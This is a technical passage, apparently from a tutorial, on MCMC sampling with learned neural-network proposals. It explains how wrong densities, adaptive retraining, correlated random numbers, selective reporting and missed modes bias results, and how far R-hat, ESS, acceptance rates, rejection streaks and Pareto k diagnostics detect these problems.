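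This can easily happen by accident. Programmers often run autoregressive models at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely choices more likely. Suppose two options have target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model has learned these exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, it draws them with probabilities proportional to 0.81 and 0.01, or about 0.988 and 0.012. If the code still computes the proposal density at a temperature of 1, the sampler accepts every proposal and draws the second option about 1.2 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

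Some networks can generate points but have no computable density. For these, Neklyudov and colleagues train a second network to estimate d(x), the probability that a point x came from the target rather than from the generator. They use d(x)/(1 − d(x)) in place of the weight. The resulting chain samples the generator's distribution multiplied by d(x)/(1 − d(x)), which equals the target only if the second network is exact. The accept/reject step therefore no longer guarantees exact sampling, although they report better image quality than the generators achieved alone.

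For proposals that depend on the current point, there is generally no comparable formula. A wrong density can break detailed balance, and the chain then converges to a distribution that has no explicit formula in terms of π, q and q′ alone.

### A network that learns during the run

Many samplers retrain the network on the chain's earlier draws. This retraining can stop the chain from preserving the target, even though each version of the network would preserve it if frozen. Roberts and Rosenthal (2005) give a small example in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*.

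The chain has four states. State 1 has probability a, state 2 has probability a³, and states 3 and 4 share the rest equally. The chain proposes either a neighbouring state or any state up to two places away, and rejects proposals that fall off either end. It switches to the wider proposal after each acceptance and to the narrower one after each rejection. This seemingly sensible tuning can trap the chain in state 1, because with the narrow proposal it can leave only through state 2, which it does with probability a²/2 per step. The probability of entering the trap is much larger, of order a. With a = 0.01, the chain enters the trap after about 1,300 steps outside it and then needs about 20,000 steps to get out. It therefore spends about 95 per cent of its time in state 1, which has 1 per cent of the target probability.

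The problem is that the choice of proposal depends on where the chain is. The narrow proposal is valid if used all the time, but this rule uses it only when the chain has difficulty moving.

Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an adaptive sampler converges to the target if each version of it would converge without further adaptation, and if two other conditions hold.

*Diminishing adaptation* requires the change that each update makes to the sampler to go to zero in probability as the run continues. The change is measured as the largest total variation distance, over all current points x, between the distributions of the next point before and after the update. The network does not have to converge, and the sum of the changes can be infinite.

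*Containment* requires that the sampler not keep getting slower. Suppose we froze the network and continued from the chain's current point. The number of steps needed to come within a given distance of the target must stay bounded in probability, meaning that for any small δ there is a number M such that, at every stage of the run, the number of steps exceeds M with probability at most δ.

The proof compares the adaptive chain with a frozen copy. Containment means that the frozen copy usually gets close to the target within some fixed number of steps M. Diminishing adaptation means that, late in the run, the network changes so little over M steps that the two chains very probably make the same moves. The adaptive chain must then also be close to the target.

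The two-mode example shows why fading updates alone are not enough. Suppose the network trains on the chain's own draws, all of which are in A, and ε starts at 10⁻⁴ and halves every 1,000 steps until a draw lands in B. The updates fade, so diminishing adaptation holds. But the time needed to reach the target is of order 1/ε, which grows without limit, so containment fails. The expected number of proposals in B over an infinite run is 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2, so the chance that the chain never reaches B is exp(−0.2), or about 82 per cent.

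Roberts and Rosenthal also show that a chain always converges in the limit if adaptation stops after a finite time. But the frozen network is then a fixed proposal, which can still miss B in a finite run. After 10,000 steps of the halving schedule, ε is about 10⁻⁷, and a chain that is still in A will probably need about ten million more steps to find B. Containment doesn't ensure that a finite run finds B either. A lower limit of 10⁻⁶ on ε satisfies containment, but four chains of 10,000 steps will still usually miss B.

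A designer can ensure diminishing adaptation by making updates smaller or less frequent. Containment is harder to establish. Craiu, Gray and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Adversarial Markov Chains, with an Application to Adaptive MCMC Algorithms*, call it "notoriously difficult to verify". They model adaptation as an adversary who can use the chain's whole history to choose its next move, but only inside a bounded region. In one of their counterexamples, the chain wanders further and further away even though the adversary acts at a single point and the chain follows rules everywhere else that would normally make it converge. They then prove that containment holds if adaptation happens only within a bounded region, jumps have a maximum length, and the densities meet some continuity conditions. A neural network retrained over the whole space does not automatically satisfy these requirements,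 and easier verification is still one of the main aims of *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026).

An adaptive sampler can converge without containment, as an example in *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows. But according to the review *Bayesian computation* (2015), a sampler that violates containment has a positive probability of being less efficient in the long run than any convergent sampler that does not adapt.

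### Flawed random numbers

All of these results assume that the random numbers are truly random. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong documented a failure of this assumption in *Monte Carlo simulations: Hidden errors from "good" random number generators* (1992). They simulated the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins whose energy and specific heat are known exactly. They used the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of spins at once and preserves the target. With a generator that physicists regarded as high quality, the results differed from the exact values by far more than the statistical error, while a simpler, older kind of generator gave more accurate results.

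The generator computed each number from two earlier ones at fixed distances back in the sequence, which made its numbers correlated. The Wolff algorithm was sensitive to these correlations because it uses a long string of random numbers to grow each cluster. A longer run would only have shrunk the error bars around the wrong value. The error could be detected because the exact answer was known, but a user of MCMC normally does not know the exact answer.

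A flow's density formula assumes that its random input z follows a particular distribution. If z follows a different one, the network draws from some q′ while outputting q, and the chain converges to the wrong target described above. Correlations between successive values of z are harder to analyse, because no fixed q′ describes them. The random number that decides acceptance must also be independent of the proposal, or the sampler won't accept moves at the rate the formula prescribes. These are reasons to check the source of random numbers separately from the network, especially if the same supplier provides both.

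### Choosing among valid draws

A network can also distort the result after the sampler has finished. Sometimes the user needs only a few draws, for example when each one is a molecular structure that a laboratory will test. If a network or a person chooses which draws to pass on, the chosen draws may not follow the target distribution even when the full set does.

Suppose a selector chooses which of k independent draws from the target the user sees. If each draw has some property with probability p, the selector can raise the probability that the user's draw has it to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ by picking a draw with the property whenever there is one. It can lower the probability to pᵏ by avoiding the property whenever possible. With ten draws from the two-mode target, the probability that the user sees B can be anything from 0.001 to 0.999. With 1,000 draws, a selector can show the user a one-in-a-thousand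 outcome 63 per cent of the time. Every draw comes from the target, so the one the user receives would not look wrong.

This freedom disappears if the user averages over all the draws, and grows with the number of draws the user doesn't see. A component that decides when to stop the chain has similar power. The convergence theorem describes the chain after a number of steps fixed in advance, so it does not cover a rule that stops the chain once it reaches a preferred region.

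Users can also make this kind of selection by accident. In the two-mode example with ε = 10⁻⁴, a chain that enters B freezes at one point for thousands of steps, which looks like a fault. An analyst might reasonably discard that chain and run another. About 37 per cent of chains never propose B, so after about eleven attempts the analyst has four clean chains, all in A, and has discarded the only evidence that B exists.

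Choosing a proposal at random, with probability proportional to its weight, avoids deliberate selection but can't make up for proposals that the network never made. Deligiannidis and colleagues compare this way of getting a single point from N proposals with running the independent chain for N steps and keeping the last point. They conclude that the chain generally gives the smaller bias. Both methods do badly in the two-mode example, because with N = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴ the chance that any proposal is in B is only 1 per cent. A chain started in A therefore ends in B at most 1 per cent of the time, and so does the weighted choice.

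### Accidental and deliberate omissions

A network can easily lose a mode by accident, because the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which many developers minimise in training, penalises this only lightly. If a network drops a mode with a share m of the target and reproduces the rest perfectly, the divergence is −ln(1 − m). This is only 0.69 when the mode holds half the target and 0.01 when it holds 1 per cent, however far away the mode is. The forward divergence, which averages over the target instead, goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

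The reverse divergence still has its minimum at the correct answer, so in principle training should recover the lost mode. In practice, the slope towards it is small. Suppose training adjusts ε in the two-mode example through its log-odds, ln(ε/(1 − ε)). The slope of the divergence is then ε(1 − ε) ln(ε/(1 − ε)), which is about −1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 10⁻⁶. Training also has to estimate this slope from the network's own draws, and with 1,000 draws per step, the draws include B in only about one step in a thousand.

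Hackett and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when training flows on a two-dimensional field theory with two modes. With the reverse divergence and default settings, the networks often ended up sampling only one mode. They explain that the part of the divergence that rewards high target density dominates early in training and concentrates the network on peaks. The part that rewards spread takes over later, and the network may then find the missing modes, but finding them can take impractically long or never happen. Networks that covered both modes still tended to underweight the region between them, sometimes badly enough to cause very long streaks of rejections.

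A developer can't detect the omission from the training loss either, because the reverse divergence can be computed only up to the unknown constant ln Z. A network that has lost B has a loss 0.69 above the minimum, but nobody knows the minimum. The forward divergence avoids the problem only if the training data include B.

Someone who trains or supplies a network could produce the same omission on purpose. If the accidental and deliberate versions have the same q, their draws have the same distribution, so no test of the draws can distinguish them, however long the run.

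It may even be impossible to tell that anything is missing. Suppose a second target has no mode B and its network matches it perfectly. If we ignore the slight overlap between the tails of A and B, its runs are identical to those of the two-mode target at ε = 10⁻⁶ unless a proposal lands in B, which happens in 4 per cent of runs of 40,000 draws. Any test that uses only the draws and their densities, and that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no B, can therefore detect the missing mode at most 9 per cent of the time. The next three sections apply the standard diagnostics to this example.

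The expected damage still depends on whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. Accidental omissions depend on things like the shape and position of a mode and the details of training. They have no particular connection to what the user wants to know, and some will have an ε large enough to produce the frozen chains that reveal them. A deliberate omission could remove the region that would change the user's decision, with an ε far below 1/n for any likely run length n. A small average error on ordinary test problems therefore shouldn't reassure a user who doesn't trust the supplier about the problem at hand.

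Evidence of intent has to come from outside the draws. An investigator could examine the training code and data, or look at what the network omits across many problems. Suppose a supplier's networks lose one of two equal modes in each of ten unrelated problems, and the lost mode is always the one unfavorable to the supplier. If each mode were equally likely to be lost by accident, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

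## Checking the chains: R-hat, autocorrelation and acceptance rate

The usual checks on an MCMC run need only the chains themselves. The user compares the chains with one another, then estimates how strongly successive draws depend on each other, and then measures how often the sampler accepts its proposals.

1. Before the run, fix the number of chains (at least four), their length and the burn-in. Scatter the starting points widely.
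2. Run the chains, drop the burn-in and keep every later draw, including the repeats that rejections produce.
3. Compute R-hat for every parameter and for the log density. Continue only if every value is below 1.01.
4. Compute the bulk and tail versions of chain ESS. Both should be at least 400.
5. Note each chain's acceptance rate and its longest streak of rejections.
6. Plot the draws of each chain. If one chain looks different from the others, find out why before removing it.

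R-hat comes before chain ESS because the ESS formulas assume the chains are already close to the target. Both thresholds come from *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019), which revised the two statistics because the versions then in use had serious flaws.

### R-hat

Suppose there are M chains with N draws each. Let W be the average of the variances within the chains, and let V be the variance of the M chain means, computed with M − 1 in the denominator. Then

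R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + V/W ).

If all the chains sample the same distribution and N is large, their means are nearly equal, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are in different places, V is large compared with W.

In the two-mode example, suppose three chains are in A and one is in B. The chain means are −5, −5, −5 and +5, so V is 25. If each chain moves freely within its mode, W is 1 and R-hat is √26, or about 5.1. With the learned proposal, R-hat is higher, about 5.9, because a chain in B stays at a single point and contributes no variance to W. If all four chains are in A, V is about 0.0001 and R-hat is 1.00.

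The basic formula misses some failures, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend three changes.

*Splitting* cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. Without it, four chains that all drift in the same direction can have the same mean and variance, and so an R-hat near 1. After splitting, the first halves differ from the second halves, which raises R-hat.

*Rank normalisation* replaces each draw by its rank r among all S draws from all chains, then replaces that rank by the normal score Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8)/(S − 1/4)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Targets with very heavy tails need this step because their variance may be infinite. When Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains from such a target, a Cauchy distribution, and shifted one chain by two units, the older split R-hat stayed very close to 1.

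*Folding* applies the same calculation to the distance of each draw from the overall median. It detects when chains have the same centre but different spreads, for example because one never reaches the tails. In another simulation, one chain of four had a third of the variance of the others, and the older R-hat was well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Users should report the larger of the folded and unfolded values.

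The threshold has also changed since 1992, when Gelman and Rubin introduced R-hat and proposed 1.1. Experience has since shown that R-hat can fall below 1.1 long before the chains converge, for instance when they first gather near the centre of the distribution and only later spread out again. In simulations with normally distributed draws, Vehtari and colleagues found that the choice of threshold greatly affects what R-hat detects.

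| Problem | Detected at 1.01 | Detected at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a trend | Trend is at least 2% of total variance | Trend is at least 30% of total variance |
| One chain has a different mean | Shift of at least 1/3 of a standard deviation | Shift of at least 1 standard deviation |
| One chain is too narrow | Its standard deviation is below 3/4 of the others' | Its standard deviation is below 1/4 of the others' |

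Rank normalisation loses information when modes are far apart, because ranks do not record distance. With three chains in A and one in B, the split, rank-normalised R-hat is about 1.5, compared with 5.1 without rank normalisation, and it would be the same if B were a thousand units away. That is still far above the threshold. But if all four chains start in A and one enters B 500 steps before the end of the run and stays frozen there, the rank-normalised value is about 1.004, which passes. The older split version gives 1.03, which fails. The jump would be obvious in a plot of the chain.

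### Nested R-hat for many short chains

Graphics processors can run thousands of chains in nearly the same time as one. The user can then take only a few draws from each chain after burn-in, but R-hat works badly on such short chains. *Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) explains why by splitting the variance of a chain's mean into two parts. The *nonstationary variance* comes from the chain's starting point and shrinks toward zero as the burn-in gets longer. The *persistent variance* is the ordinary noise in an average of a few draws, and a longer burn-in does not remove it.

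R-hat depends on the length of each chain as well as on whether the chains have converged. Even for converged chains, it tends towards at least √(1 + 1/n), where n is the effective sample size of one chain. Getting below 1.01 therefore requires an effective sample size of about 50 per chain, no matter how many chains there are. On a curved two-dimensional target, 512 chains reached the desired accuracy after a single draw each, while R-hat could still be above 1.01 after 1,000 draws each.

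Nested R-hat solves this by running the chains in groups, called *superchains*. The M chains in a group start from the same point but use different random numbers. Averaging over the group divides the persistent variance by M but leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged, because the chains share their starting point. Nested R-hat then compares group means in the same way that R-hat compares chain means. With one draw per chain, the threshold is √(1 + 1/M + τ), where τ is the tolerated nonstationary variance relative to the variance within groups. For 128 chains per group and τ = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is about 1.004.

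Nested R-hat shares R-hat's main weakness, which is that chains can agree and all be wrong. This can happen when they start close together, far from the target, and move towards it as a group. Margossian and colleagues derive the condition for avoiding this when the target and the starting distribution are both normal. For example, with groups of 16 chains, a threshold of 1.05 and a tolerated squared bias of 2 per cent of the target's variance, starting points centred five standard deviations from the target's mean need a standard deviation about seven times the target's.

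This condition was stricter than necessary for a mixture of two normals. With 1,024 groups, nested R-hat was reliable even when the starting points were less spread out. Margossian and colleagues conclude that R-hat often fails on multimodal targets because there are too few distinct starting points, not because the starting distribution is too narrow.

Grouping makes this problem worse, since 2,048 chains in 16 groups have only 16 starting points. If a random start lands in B's neighbourhood with probability 0.01, there is an 85 per cent chance that all 16 miss it. With 2,048 separate starts, the chance would be about one in a billion. Margossian and colleagues recommend between 8 and 256 groups for 2,048 chains. The upper end is safer for a user worried about missed modes, because 256 groups reduce the chance of missing B in this example to 8 per cent.

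### Chain ESS

Let ρ_t be the correlation between two draws t steps apart in a chain at equilibrium. The *integrated autocorrelation time* is

τ_int = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …),

and the chain ESS is the total number of draws divided by τ_int. If τ_int is 20, then 40,000 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 2,000 independent ones. When successive draws are negatively correlated, the ESS can exceed the number of draws. This is common for means with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but it is unlikely to hold for the mean and the variance at once. ESS always belongs to a particular quantity, so a high value for the mean does not guarantee precision for anything else.

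In practice the user has to estimate the correlations from the chains, and estimates at long lags are mostly noise. Software therefore cuts off the sum at the first pair of neighbouring estimates whose total is not positive.

*Bulk ESS* is the ESS of the rank-normalised draws and measures how well the run resolves the centre of the distribution. *Tail ESS* is the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5 per cent and 95 per cent quantiles, each calculated after replacing every draw with 1 if it lies below the quantile and 0 otherwise. Vehtari and colleagues derive their minimum ESS of 400 by requiring at least 50 for each of the eight half-chains in a four-chain run. With a smaller ESS, the estimates of variance and autocorrelation used in R-hat are unreliable.

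Their version of ESS also includes the differences between chains. When the chains are in different places, the formula treats draws within each chain as strongly correlated, even if they look independent. With three chains in A and one in B, the estimated correlation is about 0.57 at every lag, and the bulk ESS of 40,000 draws is about 7. Vehtari and colleagues note that for well-separated modes, this ESS is close to the number of modes found. Some older software sums separate estimates for each chain, which would give at least 30,000 here.

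Now suppose all four chains stay in A, where the draws are independent. The estimated τ_int is then 1 and the chain ESS is close to 40,000.

At equilibrium, the chain switches modes with probability ε per step, so the correlation between its mode now and its mode t steps later is (1 − 2ε)ᵗ. Summing these correlations over all lags, positive and negative, gives the true integrated autocorrelation time, τ_int = 1/ε − 1. For ε = 10⁻⁶ this is about a million steps, so the four chains together have an effective sample size of 0.04 for estimating B's share. The estimate misses this because a run that never left A contains only fluctuations within A.

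Users can also remove the evidence of slow mixing by *thinning*, which means keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw to save memory. Vehtari and colleagues show this on a well-known model of the effect of coaching in eight schools. In one standard formulation, the model's posterior has a narrow funnel that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has difficulty entering. With 1,000 draws per chain, the bulk and tail ESS for the variation between schools were 67 and 82, clear signs of a problem. They then ran 400,000 steps per chain, discarded half and kept every 200th of the rest. R-hat and ESS now looked fine, but the estimated mean was more than three standard deviations from the value given by a better formulation.

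The four chains had all failed in the same way to explore the funnel, and thinning had removed the stretches where they got stuck. Histograms of each chain's ranks, which Vehtari and colleagues recommend in place of the usual plots of draws against time, still showed the fault. Warnings specific to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also showed it, but a sampler with a learned proposal does not produce those warnings.

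### The starting points decide what the chains can disagree about

If chains rarely change modes, R-hat can reveal a second mode only when some chains start near it. Let p be the probability that a random start lands in B. Four chains all miss B with probability (1 − p)⁴, which is 6 per cent for p = 0.5, 66 per cent for p = 0.1 and 96 per cent for p = 0.01. With p = 0.5, there is also a 6 per cent chance that all four land in B and miss A. A 95 per cent chance of at least one start in B requires 29 chains if p is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01.

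The probability p depends on the volume from which local moves lead into B and on where the user draws starting points. It need not be close to B's share of the target probability. Most random starts may lead to a broad mode with negligible probability, and almost none to a narrow mode that holds half the probability.

Margossian, Gelman and Vehtari (2020), in *Planetary motion*, give an example of broad but unimportant modes. They simulated 40 noisy observations of a planet orbiting a star and tried to recover k, the strength of the gravitational pull, whose true value was 1. They ran eight chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from the default starting points of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics. These defaults place the starting value of k between about 0.13 and 7.4.

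The chains disagreed badly. R-hat for k was 3.15, bulk ESS was about 9, and the average of k over all chains was 4.02. Plots that included the burn-in showed that each chain had moved to a nearby mode within a few steps and stayed there. Run times ranged from about a second to 75 minutes per chain.

The extra modes come from the geometry of the orbit. A stronger pull makes the orbit smaller and faster, so for large k the simulated planet goes round several times during the observation period. At certain values of k, its positions line up better with the observed ones than at nearby values, which creates a local peak in the posterior. More data would make these peaks sharper.

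R-hat showed that something was wrong, but not which chains to trust. Margossian and colleagues compared each chain's predictions with the data and found that only those from chains near k = 1 fitted. Since this version of the model had a single unknown, they could also calculate the posterior density on a grid, which showed that the peaks at larger k held a negligible share of the probability.

They then chose the starting points with Pathfinder, an algorithm that runs an optimiser from many places (here 40), builds a normal approximation along each path and uses importance weights to select among them. All eight chains that started from its output settled near k = 1. R-hat fell to 1.00, bulk ESS rose to 1,457 and the whole run took 1.4 seconds.

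The grid calculation confirms that this result was right. But R-hat fell because the chains no longer started in different modes, even though the barriers between the modes were still there. If Pathfinder had wrongly dropped an important mode, R-hat would have been just as low.

This problem is worse when the proposal network also supplies the starting points. In the two-mode example, p then equals ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁶ all four starts are in A with probability 99.9996 per cent. Drawing four starts from the network is equivalent to adding four proposals to the 40,000 the run already makes, so multiple chains provide almost no extra protection. R-hat can test the network only if the starting points come from another source.

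### Acceptance rates and rejection streaks

For a learned independent proposal, the acceptance rate is a poor guide to missed modes. The sampler accepts every proposal if the network matches the target perfectly, but it can also do so while missing a mode. In the two-mode example with a tiny ε, a chain in A accepts everything, so the user sees a rate of 100 per cent. Over an infinite run the rate would be about 50 per cent, because the chain would spend half its time in B, rejecting nearly every proposal.

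Hackett and colleagues point out that this gap cannot get much bigger. For a target with two equal modes, losing one inflates the observed acceptance rate by only about a factor of two, because the missing rejections could fill at most half of the run. The user also doesn't know the long-run rate, so they have nothing to compare the observed rate with.

Their experiments show that the acceptance rate can also look good when the network does cover both modes. They studied a field on a 10 × 10 grid whose distribution has two modes, one where the field is mostly positive and one where it is mostly negative. For this target, they could get reliable reference answers from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with occasional proposals to reverse the sign of the whole field. They trained flows by several methods designed to capture both modes and built a chain from a million proposals from each flow.

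The acceptance rates were between about 30 and 90 per cent. Most of the averages agreed with the reference values, but a few were many standard deviations away. When Hackett and colleagues drew another million proposals from the same network, they sometimes got very different error bars.

The cause was the underweighted region between the modes. Hackett and colleagues examined in detail one network trained on the reference samples, because this method had produced the best flows. In the underweighted region, the target density was more than five times the network's. The region held only about 0.05 per cent of the target's probability, so a chain seldom entered it, but a streak of rejections followed when it did.

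To estimate the lengths of the streaks without running the chain through them, they took points in this region from the reference samples. At each step, an independent chain at a point x leaves it with a fixed probability a(x) that depends only on the weight at x. The number of rejections before it leaves therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean (1 − a(x))/a(x), and they estimated a(x) from ordinary network draws. The typical streak was about 1,000 steps, and the longest expected streak among the 800 points they examined was about 100 million steps.

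The autocorrelation time was of order one when calculated from the network's own chains, but either infinite or too long to estimate when calculated with the reference samples. The acceptance rate hardly changed between the two calculations because the region contains so little of the target's probability.

Hackett and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chains that both accept half of their proposals. One accepts every other proposal and mixes quickly. The other accepts every proposal in the first half of the run and none in the second, so half of its draws are copies of a single point.

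The longest rejection streak separates these cases and is easy to record. If a sampler accepted each proposal with probability 0.5 wherever the chain was, the longest streak in 40,000 steps would be about 15. A streak of 500 shows that the chain has reached a place where the network's density is much too low. The chain that entered B 500 steps before the end would clearly fail this check, even though its rank-normalised R-hat was 1.004. The user should record streaks before thinning the chain, because thinning shortens them.

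Hackett and colleagues also tested a remedy, inserting one step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo after every 1,000 network proposals. The longest expected streak fell from about 100 million to about 10,000. The local step usually carries the chain out of the badly modelled region because that region is small. It would not help in the same way if the network missed all of mode B, because a local step from inside B normally ends in B.

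A long streak of rejections is stronger evidence of a problem than the absence of one is evidence that the chain is sound. In the two-mode example at ε = 10⁻⁶, a chain that stays in A never rejects a proposal, and only a visit to B would produce a streak.

### Stopping when a diagnostic passes

Stopping a run as soon as R-hat falls below the threshold can bias the estimates, because the decision to stop depends on the draws, and the draws that lead to it are not typical of the chain. The same problem arises when a diagnostic determines the end of the burn-in. *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics* (Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal, 1999) showed that some ways of using convergence diagnostics can bias the estimates.

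In the two-mode example with ε = 10⁻⁴, suppose a user starts four chains in A, checks R-hat every 1,000 steps and stops when it passes. At the first check, the probability that no chain has reached B is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent. In all of those runs R-hat is about 1.00 because every chain is still in A, so the user stops with no draws from B. If the user had instead fixed the run length in advance at a million steps per chain, the four chains together would have switched modes about 400 times, enough to estimate B's share with a standard error of about 0.025.

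Cowles and colleagues recommend running one or more pilot chains, using their diagnostics to choose the length of the burn-in, and then basing the estimates on a separate long chain. The decision about which draws to keep then doesn't depend on the draws themselves. The length of the final chain still has to be chosen without relying on the pilots, because a short run will look sufficient if the pilots never leave A.

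### What steering the checks can detect

The table shows the results of the checks for five versions of the two-mode example. Each version has four chains of 10,000 steps, and R-hat is split and rank-normalised. All chains start in A unless the table gives a different start.

| What happens in the run | R-hat | Chain ESS | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is perfect and proposes both modes equally | 1.00 | about 40,000 | 100% |
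| ε = 10⁻⁶, and no chain leaves A | 1.00 | about 40,000 | 100% |
| ε = 10⁻⁶, and one chain starts in B | 1.5 | below 10 | 75% |
| ε = 10⁻⁴, and one chain enters B after 6,000 steps and stays | 1.2 | far below 400 | 90% |
| The network draws from B one time in ten but outputs a density of half A and half B | 1.00 | about 40,000 | 100% |

Steering shows up in these numbers when it makes chains disagree or get stuck. A network that makes B hard to reach is detectable if a chain starts in B, or if ε is large enough for a chain to enter B during the run. Neither is likely if the supplier chooses the starting points and sets ε far below one over the number of draws.

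A false density is harder to catch because it does not slow the chains down. More chains and better starting points would only make them agree more closely on the wrong share for B. The same is true of a defective random number generator that distorts every chain in the same way.

Chains from an adaptive sampler can also agree on a wrong answer. In Roberts and Rosenthal's four-state example, several chains of ten million steps would all spend too much of their time in the trap, by about the same amount, so R-hat would be close to 1.

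These checks do not detect selection after the run when the selector can discard whole chains, such as those that freeze. They are meaningful only if the user applies them to every chain that was started, including those that looked broken.

R-hat and chain ESS also depend only on where the chains went. They don't use the unnormalized target density or the network's proposal density, both of which the sampler has already calculated for every proposal.

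## Checking the importance weights: effective sample size and Pareto k

The importance weights, w = π_u(y)/q(y) for each proposal y, show how well the network matches the target at the points it proposes. Users usually summarise them with an effective sample size and a number called Pareto k.

Both summaries apply to networks that make independent proposals. They should be computed from all the proposals, including the rejected ones, rather than from the chain's own draws, because the accept/reject step repeats points with high weights. The examples below take Z = 1.

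### Effective sample size from the weights

For n proposals, the weight ESS is

(Σw)² / Σw².

The weight ESS is n if all the weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the others combined. With nine weights of 1 and one weight of 9, it is 18²/90 = 3.6, so the ten weighted draws are about as informative as 3.6 independent draws from the target. Dividing the weight ESS by n gives a rate between 0 and 1.

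As n grows, the rate approaches a fixed value. For a network that is exact within each mode but gives mode j the share qⱼ instead of the correct pⱼ, this value is 1/Σ(pⱼ²/qⱼ). In the two-mode example, it is 4ε(1 − ε). A network that proposes B one time in ten has a rate of 0.36, so 40,000 proposals are equivalent to 14,400 draws. At ε = 10⁻⁶, they are equivalent to 0.16 of a draw. These are limiting values, however, and the user only has an estimate from the proposals in the run.

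### Pareto k

An effective sample size describes only the weights already drawn. If their distribution has a heavy tail, further proposals will keep producing weights far larger than all the earlier ones. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) use the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail is.

1. Sort the S weights and take the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. For 40,000 weights, M is 600.
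2. Let u be the next largest weight. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the M weights above u. Its density is p(y) = (1/σ)(1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1), where σ sets the scale and k the shape.
3. Compare the estimated k with min(1 − 1/log₁₀S, 0.7). If k is higher, treat the weighted estimates as unreliable.
4. If k is below the threshold, replace the M largest weights by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none of them above the largest original weight. This is the smoothing in the method's name.

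The choice of distribution is based on a theorem from the 1970s. Under conditions that most textbook distributions satisfy, the part of a distribution above a high enough cut-off is approximately generalised Pareto, whatever the rest looks like.

For positive k, the probability that a weight exceeds y falls roughly as y^(−1/k), so the mean of wᵐ is finite only if m is below 1/k. If k is below ½, the variance of the weights is finite and the error of a weighted average shrinks as 1/√S. If k is between ½ and 1, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and the error shrinks only as S^(k−1). At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times as many when k is below ½. An estimate of k from a finite sample can reach 1, although the true k cannot because the mean weight, Z, is finite.

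For example, if the target is normal with variance 1 and the network proposes from a normal with the same centre but a smaller variance s², then k = 1 − s². A proposal with variance 0.5 has k = 0.5, and one with variance 0.2 has k = 0.8.

The value of k also affects how fast the chain is guaranteed to converge. The convergence result of Deligiannidis and colleagues requires the average of wᵖ to be finite, which holds for p below 1/k. At k = 0.7, reducing the upper bound on the chain's distance from the target tenfold takes more than 200 times as many steps.

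The threshold for k comes from the number of draws, S, needed for the smoothed estimate. Vehtari and colleagues put this at about 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 draws for k = 0.5, about 2,000 for 0.7, 100,000 for 0.8 and ten billion for 0.9. Solving for k gives a threshold of 1 − 1/log₁₀S. They cap it at 0.7 because, above that value, the error is dominated by bias from the smoothing, which the usual error estimate omits.

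A high k reliably shows that the weights already drawn are too uneven for the sample size. This holds even if the weights have an upper limit, which guarantees that their variance is finite. In one published example, the target is a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions, and the proposal is a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with the same variances. In 1,024 dimensions, no weight can exceed about 2 × 10⁷⁷, but 10,000 draws came nowhere near this limit, and the estimates behaved as if it did not exist. By 128 dimensions, all but a few of the weights were practically zero. The estimated k rose above 0.7 as the dimension grew, whereas a proof of finite variance would have reassured the user.

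### The two-mode example with 40,000 proposals

At ε = 10⁻⁶, a proposal in A has weight 0.5 and one in B has weight 500,000. The outcome depends almost entirely on how many of the 40,000 proposals land in B.

| Proposals in B | Probability | Weight ESS | Estimated share of B | Average weight (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 40,000 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.08 | 96% | 13 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 2.08 | 98% | 25.5 |

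In 96 per cent of runs the weights are constant and the ESS is at its maximum. A single proposal in B lowers it to about 1.1. The estimated share of B then jumps from 0 to 96 per cent, which is also far from the correct 50, but the user can at least tell from the low ESS that the run has failed.

Pareto k does no better when every proposal is in A. The 600 largest weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit. A real network would be slightly wrong within A, and k would then reflect this small error. For example, if the network's version of A had variance 0.95 instead of 1, k would be 0.05. The fitted curve extrapolates from the observed weights to larger ones, which works if the unobserved part of the tail follows the same pattern. It can't predict B's weight of 500,000, because B is a separate region that has contributed nothing to the fit.

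Even if one proposal lands in B, k may not rise above the threshold. Suppose the other 599 weights exceed u by exponentially distributed amounts with mean 0.01. A maximum-likelihood fit to all 600 then gives k of roughly 0.4, because one outlier has limited influence on the estimated shape. Smoothing would replace the weight of 500,000 with about 1. The estimated share of B would fall from 96 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent, and the ESS of the smoothed weights would return to nearly 40,000. A user who suspects missed modes should therefore calculate the ESS from the raw weights and check the largest weight before smoothing.

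Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct an example in which a thick tail looks thin, but report seeing this in their simulations and applications only with very small samples. In most of their examples, the mismatch between proposal and target is gradual, so moderately large weights turn up before the extreme ones. A network that has lost a whole mode may not produce those moderately large weights as a warning.

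### How many draws importance sampling needs

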